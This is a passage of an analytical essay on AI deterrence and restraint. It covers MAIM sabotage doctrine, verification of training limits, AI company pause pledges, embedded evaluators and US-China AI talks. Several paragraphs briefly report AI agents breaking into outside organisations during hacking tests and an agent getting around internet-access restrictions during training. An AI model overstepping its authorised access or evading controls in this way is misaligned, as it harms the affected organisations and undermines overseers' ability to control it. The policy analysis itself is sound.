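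Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to make threats of sabotage less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects they found threatening and how they might respond. They would improve their monitoring to avoid attacks on data centres that only run consumer services. They would build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them against sabotage in ways that might alarm a rival. In time, inspections could replace some of the spying.

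Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, found it unclear whether MAIM was a forecast or a recommendation. Its supporters treat it as both. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which favours MAIM, predicts that it will become the default regime but also lays out what the United States must tell its rivals for it to work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund urges policymakers to put the strategy into action. A defender of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, conceded that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. The commenter forecast that states can find and cripple large AI projects and will have reasons to do so, and recommended that states keep those projects vulnerable even as the technology changes.

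There is little sign so far that the forecast is coming true. The RAND researcher Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither government seems to be thinking this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress.

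Governments may be secretly preparing to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on these projects or plan ways to disrupt them. But a plan can't deter anyone if it is kept secret, as the Soviet dead hand was.

### Can a state tell when a rival has gone too far?

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which the threatener will act. The target must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the threatener must be able to see the target cross it, and both must know where it is. The threatener must also be able and willing to act. The harm it threatens must outweigh the target's gain, and the target must take both into account.

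Hendrycks has proposed a red line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. But companies may approach this line gradually. If AI did 60% of a company's research one year, 75% the next and 90% the year after, no single step would look like the moment to attack. This is the salami tactics problem again, except that the company may be advancing in small steps because that is how research progresses. MIRI argues that moving the line back to the abilities that make a recursion possible doesn't solve the problem, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too.

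The threshold for other dangerous systems is also vague. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that a system with superhuman ability in cyberattacks or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks said it would depend.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. Courts enforce laws that require "reasonable" conduct, and governments can clarify their positions through talks as the technology develops. They agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. This is a fair reply, but an ambiguous line works best when the target can stay well away from it, and a company that has to keep improving its models to survive can't easily do so.

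Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when it has been crossed. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips, computing power and data centres are incomplete guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials, partly because better algorithms had reduced the computing power it needed. Spies might also have to watch dozens of sites run by many companies, and some of those companies would be trying to look less advanced than they were.

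Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a recursion. Intelligence agencies would detect a real one 80% of the time, but if there were none, they would still raise an alarm 10% of the time. After an alarm, the chance of a real recursion is only about 30%. Assume that a recursion would be decisive if nobody stopped it. By the earlier calculation of when an attack is worthwhile, a government that thought its attack had a 50% chance of success would attack after an alarm if it put the risk of nuclear war at 2%, but not at 5%. About 70% of such attacks would hit a project that had not begun a recursion, and the agencies would miss one real recursion in five.

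Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is partly right, since a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine of doing so. But a policy of attacking projects that come too close gives those projects a stronger reason to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the threat of sabotage would help states demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat works only if the state can already see what it would be inspecting. This problem is easier to solve if spies can identify large projects without inspections, and harder if the decisive work is in software.

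A fast recursion would make all of this more difficult. MIRI notes that some people expect a recursion to produce superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. The faster the recursion, the less time a rival has to climb the escalation ladder, and the stronger the case for skipping the lower steps. If a recursion took three months, and a state needed one month to detect it and another to see whether each response had worked, it could try only two responses. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a recursion is dangerous because it could quickly give one state an overwhelming advantage. A faster recursion would therefore strengthen the case for attacking while leaving a rival less time to be sure that it should.

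### Can sabotage stop a project for long?

Deterrence by denial tries to convince the target that the forbidden act will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. The lower steps of MAIM's ladder depend on denial, and MIRI doubts that sabotage can do much to make a rival's project fail. Developers who discover tampering with a model can restore an earlier version. Damage to hardware may be limited too. By MIRI's account, Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

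MIRI also draws on two simulation exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. The writer had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though this evidence comes from only a few games with invented rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja think present-day projects are much easier to disrupt because they depend on hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips has weak points that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money away from the race. However, blocking the chip supply for months or years would delay a project, not necessarily stop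 it.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a more basic objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A state that obeys the threat gives up its project, which is much the same as the penalty it risks by disobeying.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, a project to build it costs 10, and holding back is worth 0. If sabotage takes away only the project, the state should race unless sabotage is more than 90% likely to succeed. If the attacker also does 40 units of damage elsewhere, whether or not it stops the project, the threshold falls to 50%. This is why MIRI expects a MAIM threat to rely on punishment in the end, which makes the threat more dangerous to carry out.

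Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state has to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. The threat may also push it towards safer methods. If a slower path to AI cost the same, was worth 40 and didn't provoke sabotage, the state would abandon the recursion once sabotage was more than 60% likely to succeed. A threat too weak to stop a state from building advanced AI could therefore still change how it does so, provided its rival would leave the slower project alone.

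They also require only that MAIM hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can arrange something more stable. By that standard a delay is valuable, but it may also help the leader. Suppose one side is 24 months from superintelligence and the other is 30. If mutual sabotage halves the speed of both, they will finish in 48 and 60 months. That gives them two more years to negotiate, but it also extends the leader's lead from six months to a year.

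MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or building data centres large enough for frontier AI. Chip factories and data centres are easier to see and would take longer to rebuild. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and they might have to threaten force over projects that were still years from being dangerous.

### Would a government risk war?

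The small, deniable attacks that a government would be most willing to carry out are the least likely to succeed. Many of the attacks that might stop a project would be acts of war. Mazarr, summarising his earlier essay with Rehman and Mueller, says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war.

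A state can also deter sabotage of its own AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to defend MAIM. They note that nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly how damaging an attack would have to be to trigger a nuclear response. If that shows that vague threats work, it also suggests that the United States could deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

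A state could also make the opposite commitment. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit to massive retaliation for any MAIM attack while hiding and hardening its projects. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. If China had already committed to attacking any recursion, the two commitments could conflict, as incompatible demands do in Crawford's model of bargaining.

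The escalation ladder partly solves the credibility problem, because climbing it is a form of brinkmanship, which can be credible even when a threat to bomb data centres isn't. As usual with brinkmanship, though, the conflict may escalate dangerously when neither side knows which of them is more resolute.

Supporters and critics also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion, and that disrupting it is self-defence. Most governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the danger, and they compare it to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That change would make the threat more credible, but it could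 give governments an excuse to attack projects that posed no such danger.

### Is a state that holds back safe?

MIRI's seven conditions don't include assurance, although MIRI recommends further work on it. Without assurance, obeying the threat may be as dangerous as defying it, and a state has less to lose by defying it the more it fears its rival. In the example above, holding back was worth 0. Suppose instead that a state expects its rival to reach superintelligence if it doesn't do so itself, and that being dominated is worth −100. It should then race unless sabotage is more than 95% likely to stop it, or more than 75% likely if the attacker would also do 40 units of damage elsewhere.

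Hendrycks and Khoja want both sides' projects to stay visible and vulnerable, so that a state that holds back can still stop the other from racing ahead. This could reassure each state that it won't be overtaken, but it offers less assurance against sabotage, because a vulnerable project can be attacked for any reason. A rival might want to slow a competitor that had obeyed every red line. In Root's simplest model of the race, each side sabotages the other even when both are cautious. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that AI facilities could also become targets in a war over something else, such as Taiwan.

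Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, or knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. This is true of the threat, but the promise not to sabotage a project that stays within the limits does depend on attribution. If such a project suffers a series of unexplained failures, its government can't tell whether its rival has broken its word, a third country is responsible or its own engineers have made a mistake. The government may then decide that staying within the limits has gained it nothing.

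The arrangement is also less mutual than its name suggests. A country with no important AI project has none to lose, and a country that is far behind might gladly accept the loss of its own project if the leader lost its project too. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

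### Why MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks, including a clear trigger and near-certain retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. In their description it is preemption, like the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. But the attack would really be preventive, and that makes waiting dangerous in a way that MAD does not:

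| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| When the other side responds | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities and industry | AI projects |
| What happens if a state waits | It can still retaliate | It may lose its chance to act |

A secure second-strike capability lets a government wait out an alarm. Under MAIM, if a government waits, its rival's AI may become good enough to block any sabotage. Mazarr therefore says MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. He and his co-authors warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

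Protecting a project could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of stopping a project today, but will have only a 20% chance once the rival has hardened its data centres. If the attack carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, then by the earlier calculation it is worthwhile today if the chance of the project being decisive is above 38%. After the hardening, that chance would have to be above 83%. A government that puts it at 60% might have preferred to wait for better intelligence, but would find an attack worthwhile only before the hardening is finished.

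Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers describes a further danger, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay questioned whether sabotaging a rival's project would stop the rival from sabotaging yours. This is a good reply for now, because destroying a data centre leaves the other side's missiles and hackers in place. A state therefore gains less by going first than Israel did in 1967. It would gain more if the AI it attacked were also running the rival's cyber forces.

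Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with a race that has no agreed limits, in which frightened governments improvise, so their case doesn't depend on MAIM being as stable as MAD. Talking about red lines and starting with small responses would probably be safer than such a race. It is harder to show that a policy of preventive sabotage would be safer than one that tries to make preventive attack less attractive.

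### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller takes the second approach in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He asks how a state can persuade a rival not to attack its AI projects and sorts the options into three groups.

A state can **protect** its facilities by defending them, hiding them, or spreading them out so that no single loss is fatal. It pays for this in advance whatever its rival does, and the rival can look for whatever remains unprotected. Lowering an attack's chance of success is not enough, because a rival may still try if attacking takes little effort and carries little risk. Mueller also counts attacking the rival's offensive forces as protection, which carries the same danger of escalation as MAIM.

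A state can threaten to retaliate against attacks on its AI facilities. The American and Chinese armed forces probably already deter large strikes, but threats are less effective against small attacks that are hard to trace. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may not be enough to deter an attack, particularly if the attacker is losing the race.

A state can reassure a rival by making peace more attractive, for example through joint research or openness about its plans. Such benefits work best if they continue over time and stop when the other side misbehaves. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and suggests that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

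The three approaches can interfere with each other. A state can't protect its projects as fully as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival, as MAIM recommends. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also give the rival better means of attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that avoid these conflicts, such as spare capacity and better tracing of attacks, which protect a state without threatening anyone. However, companies may resist paying for spare capacity.

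He also argues that the leader in the race should avoid exaggerating what AGI could do in war, because a rival's decision to attack depends on what it believes AGI could do. AI companies have the opposite incentive, since dramatic claims attract investment. MAIM has a similar difficulty, because convincing governments that superintelligence would be decisive makes their threats of sabotage more believable but also makes the prize more tempting. If the prize's value in the example rises from 100 to 300, sabotage alone has to be about 97% likely to succeed, instead of 90%, before a state gives up.

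### Resilience and restraint

The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, described earlier, relies mainly on protection, which would give a rival less reason to attack and less to gain from aggression. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they want to keep American leaders' options open however the technology develops.

MAIM and AGI Rideout therefore give opposite advice about AI facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. This is a serious objection if superintelligence would be decisive, because a rival that could no longer sabotage the project might go to war. If superintelligence would not be decisive, resilience prevents needless attacks and leaves the rival with little to fear. The danger is greatest while the protection is incomplete, so measures a state can introduce quickly and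 openly are safer than a long programme of underground construction.

Resilience may also be less of a competitive disadvantage than it seems. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that even a small advantage in coping with AI accidents could compound into a decisive competitive edge. But the paper is about accidents, and a deliberate attacker would look for weaknesses that accidents had not revealed.

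Mazarr combines resilience with reassurance in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare all of society for AI-related attacks and accidents. It would keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

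His strategy depends on a different forecast from the one behind MAIM. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing before some discoveries become useful. No country would then gain control over the others in a single moment, and the main dangers would be a series of smaller ones, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen.

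If he is right, threatening to bomb data centres would add danger for little benefit. But he concedes that leaders might change their minds if they saw a single threshold that could mean strategic defeat. A promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep, and he accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Continued investment could also look like racing, which would weaken the reassurance.

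Some of the critics also proposed these alternatives. Mueller and Mazarr both helped write the RAND reply to MAIM, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. No real crisis has tested either side's forecasts.

A narrower promise might combine some advantages of both approaches. Each government could pledge not to sabotage ordinary AI development, while still threatening to sabotage a recursion. A state that held back would then have the assurance that MAIM otherwise lacks, and a frightened government would give up less than if it promised never to attack. But each side would still have to recognise a recursion, and convince the other that its own research was not one.

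## Promises of restraint between AI companies and between states

A government can't easily prove that it will leave a rival's AI projects alone, nor can a company easily prove that it will stop training a dangerous model. How far others can rely on such promises depends on what binds the side that makes them, who would notice a breach, and what that side would lose by breaking them.

A promise of restraint can be unilateral, applying regardless of what rivals do, or conditional on their actions. Either kind is enforceable if someone else can detect and penalise a breach. AI companies have made many such promises but have mostly judged their own compliance.

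### Pledges to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The promise was public but unilateral. Only Anthropic could decide whether its measures were adequate, and nothing stopped the company from rewriting the policy.

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause AI development in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic is not known to have paused under the old pledge, so it is unclear whether the company would have kept it.

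The new condition makes the promise easier to keep but less useful. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions even without a promise. The danger comes in a close race, where the new condition leaves Anthropic free to continue. Anthropic would argue that pausing alone might only let a less careful rival finish first. Tan's model predicts the choice to continue when a rival is sure to go ahead anyway.

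OpenAI's promise has been conditional since it published the current version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

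Suppose five companies with such a clause all keep their safeguards at level 10, and then one drops to 4. The other four could each go down to 5 and still be more protective than the first. This might deter the first company from cutting corners, since it would gain less if it expected the others to follow. But everyone would have to agree on what counts as a comparable safeguard, and OpenAI's rules leave that decision to OpenAI.

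California law has made some of these promises partly enforceable. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A company can still weaken its framework without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### Stopping without having promised to

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had discovered that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company halted outside cyber evaluations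 and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

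These decisions show that a leading company can stop without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence that it would keep a promise to stop, because even a company that cared only about profit might shelve a product that disobeyed its customers. Holding back a reliable and highly lucrative model that might endanger people other than its customers would be stronger evidence.

The pauses weren't reciprocal. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's wider pause. Outsiders could not independently check how much work had stopped or whether the new safeguards justified resuming it.

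### Letting outsiders check

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination between governments worldwide. Amodei wanted enough time for safeguards to keep up and for outsiders to examine them, but he was not calling for a halt to training.

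Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator can reveal whether a company is keeping its other promises, though it doesn't slow the company down. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could follow a model through training and talk to staff. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

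On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for a breach. Trump had just praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026), so companies had little reason to expect him to punish one.

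The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited sources who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that staff might take trade secrets to a competitor. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text.

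Anthropic has since begun to carry out its pledge. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. It described the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

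One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

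That last right gives OpenAI a reason to withhold little, because readers who know it has withheld something can assume that it was bad. But they get no such warning about problems in parts of the company that evaluators never see.

Evaluators also depend on staff being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

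An evaluator that depends on a company's fees also has a reason not to offend it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments. METR still depends on companies for access to their unreleased models, and a company could withdraw that access after a critical report.

| Promise | Who can see a breach | What a breach costs | Record by late November 2026 |
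|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (unilateral) | Mostly Anthropic | Reputation | Anthropic dropped it in February |
| OpenAI's safeguards (conditional on rivals) | Mostly OpenAI | Reputation, and possibly a fine in California | Hard for outsiders to judge |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (unilateral) | The evaluators | Reputation | METR's access has begun |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators (made to match Anthropic's) | The evaluators | Reputation | Started, but with less access than Altman pledged |
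| White House accord (voluntary and collective) | Auditors the companies choose | Reputation | Too early to judge as a whole |

None of these promises commits a company to slow down if a rival does. Amodei's second step was a commitment of that kind, and it is harder than the first because companies would need to check one another's compliance as well as their own.

### Why rivals resist inspection

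Rival governments have a stronger reason than rival companies to keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that an inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides keep arming even though they would prefer an agreement. In Iraq in the 1990s, one of their cases, inspectors who could find hidden weapons could also learn things that would help the United States attack the regime.

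Suppose an agreement to limit AI is worth 10 to each of two states, and an unrestricted race is worth 0. A state that cheats undetected gets 25. If inspectors catch the state cheating, the agreement collapses and the state gets 0. Inspectors who see a share *m* of a state's AI work catch cheating with probability *m*, so cheating is worth 25(1 − *m*) on average. They have to see at least 60% of the work for cheating to be worth no more than the 10 from complying.

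Inspection also exposes secrets. If each state would lose 12 by exposing all of its work, it loses 7.2 by showing inspectors 60%, and the agreement is still worth having. If full exposure would mean a loss of 20, each state loses 12 from the same inspections, and both would rather race. They would prefer the agreement only if they showed at most half of their work, which isn't enough to prevent cheating.

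Each side also learns the other's secrets, but this doesn't necessarily make up for the loss. If each learns how to disable the other's forces, both have more to gain by striking first.

### The dead zone and the AI cartel

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe apply this argument to AI in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They say AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and both the economy and the armed forces rely on it widely. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but one trying to find out what an AI model is for might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the state's plans for using it. In the example, this puts the loss from full exposure closer to 20 than to 12.

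For this reason they reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA and suggest that governments instead make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. There is a precedent in rocketry. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. They later put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, but kept launching space rockets from above ground. This made the two easy to distinguish, although that hadn't been the purpose.

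Governments could do something similar on purpose by requiring military AI to run on distinctive chips and separate networks, or to carry a digital watermark that inspectors could check. If inspectors could then catch 60% of cheating by looking at only 30% of a state's AI work, the loss from exposure in the harder case would be 6 instead of 12, and an agreement would again be worthwhile.

Vaynman and Volpe think the leading states and companies could enforce these rules as an "AI cartel". Members would share military AI only with countries that adopted the same markers, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports to countries that accept safeguards. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. If governments bought only certified systems, for instance, a company outside the cartel could lose access to important markets. The American chemical industry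 faced a similar choice over the Chemical Weapons Convention, since exclusion could have cost it up to $600 million a year.

A marker identifies the military systems of states that comply, but a state that cheats would leave it off, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. Inspectors would still need a way to find unmarked military systems. Distinctive hardware is a better safeguard than a watermark if ordinary chips can't do the same job.

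The cartel would also do little to stop a race to superintelligence, since a company can train a dangerous model for civilian purposes. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan works only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it, and if being first to AGI doesn't let a state eliminate its rivals. Fearon thinks racing for AGI is unnecessary under roughly the same conditions. A government that believes AGI would be decisive has the strongest reason both to want limits and to expect others to break them.

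### Counting chips and checking training runs

Governments can see some parts of AI development without learning how a model works. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) reviews ten ways to check compliance, including satellite images, energy use, customs records, whistleblowers, inspections of data centres and chips that report their own location. Most of these methods are meant to detect large amounts of computing power, which is hard to hide.

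*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to verify limits on AI training. Each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the run to confirm that it produced those fingerprints. They would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that a developer couldn't use unregistered ones.

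Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country has a million registered chips and uses 2% of them in a forbidden training run, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. If the run uses only 0.1% of the chips, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

Checking a sample of registered chips can't reveal a training run on unregistered ones. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the size at which European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A modern chip might perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and be busy 40% of the time. A thousand hidden chips could then complete a run of that size in about 290 days. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, then two years later the same chips could train an equally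 capable model in about a month. A fixed limit would therefore become easier to evade, and governments would have to keep lowering it.

Chips are already hard to track. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite Singapore's charges against three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying to access restricted American chips through cloud services. A treaty would have to address remote use as well as smuggling.

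Repeating a training run also means giving somebody the code and data, which raises Coe and Vaynman's trade-off again. Shavit suggests doing this at a data centre that both sides trust, though rivals may find it hard to agree on one. His method also covers only training, so a developer that stayed within the limit could still make a model more capable by running more copies of it or letting each copy work for longer.

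Promises about what a model can do are even harder to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent test for dangerous behaviour in an AI model. Techniques for studying a model's internal workings don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

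Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of war through openness without limiting anyone's weapons. The United States and China have begun with such measures.

### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At a summit later that week, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold regular talks. The White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

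Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November that the two sides expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that they would take the dialogue further when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

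The attack on Hugging Face shows why a warning channel between governments might matter. If escaped American AI agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials might have thought the attack was deliberate. A phone call couldn't prove it was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. But American officials could also use the channel to send technical records that would be hard to fake in a few hours, and an early warning could help the victim limit the damage.

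In the race models, mutual caution often fails because the two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is. Sharing test methods could also help reduce that disagreement. If American and Chinese researchers ran the same tests and got the same alarming results, neither government would have to trust the other's account of the danger. But the tests might also teach each side how to build more capable models, so the two governments will probably share them selectively.

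Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

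This goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which concerned only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Bessent spoke both of "any military decisions" and of "major military actions", and an automated defence that shoots down a missile might break a limit on the first but not on the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in an interview with VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there were clear limits on which decisions humans had to make.

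A breach would also be hard to detect, because an army could require an officer's approval in peacetime and remove that step from the software when a war began. The promise may still be fairly easy to keep, because commanders have their own reasons to want control over their weapons.

Despite the talks, the United States and China are still competing over the technology itself. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent treated the military understanding and the AI race as separate, and said the United States had to stay ahead.

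Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed to some joint guardrails (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). In Shenzhen he had opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle AI. These statements are compatible if he meant rules that wouldn't slow either country down. By late November, the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but had announced no limit on how either could develop AI.

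### Would restraint hand China the lead?

Dodge and Hochberg think any such limit would favour China. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China would gain from slowing everyone down because it is behind in the best models and chips. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China and its allies the equipment they need to compete.

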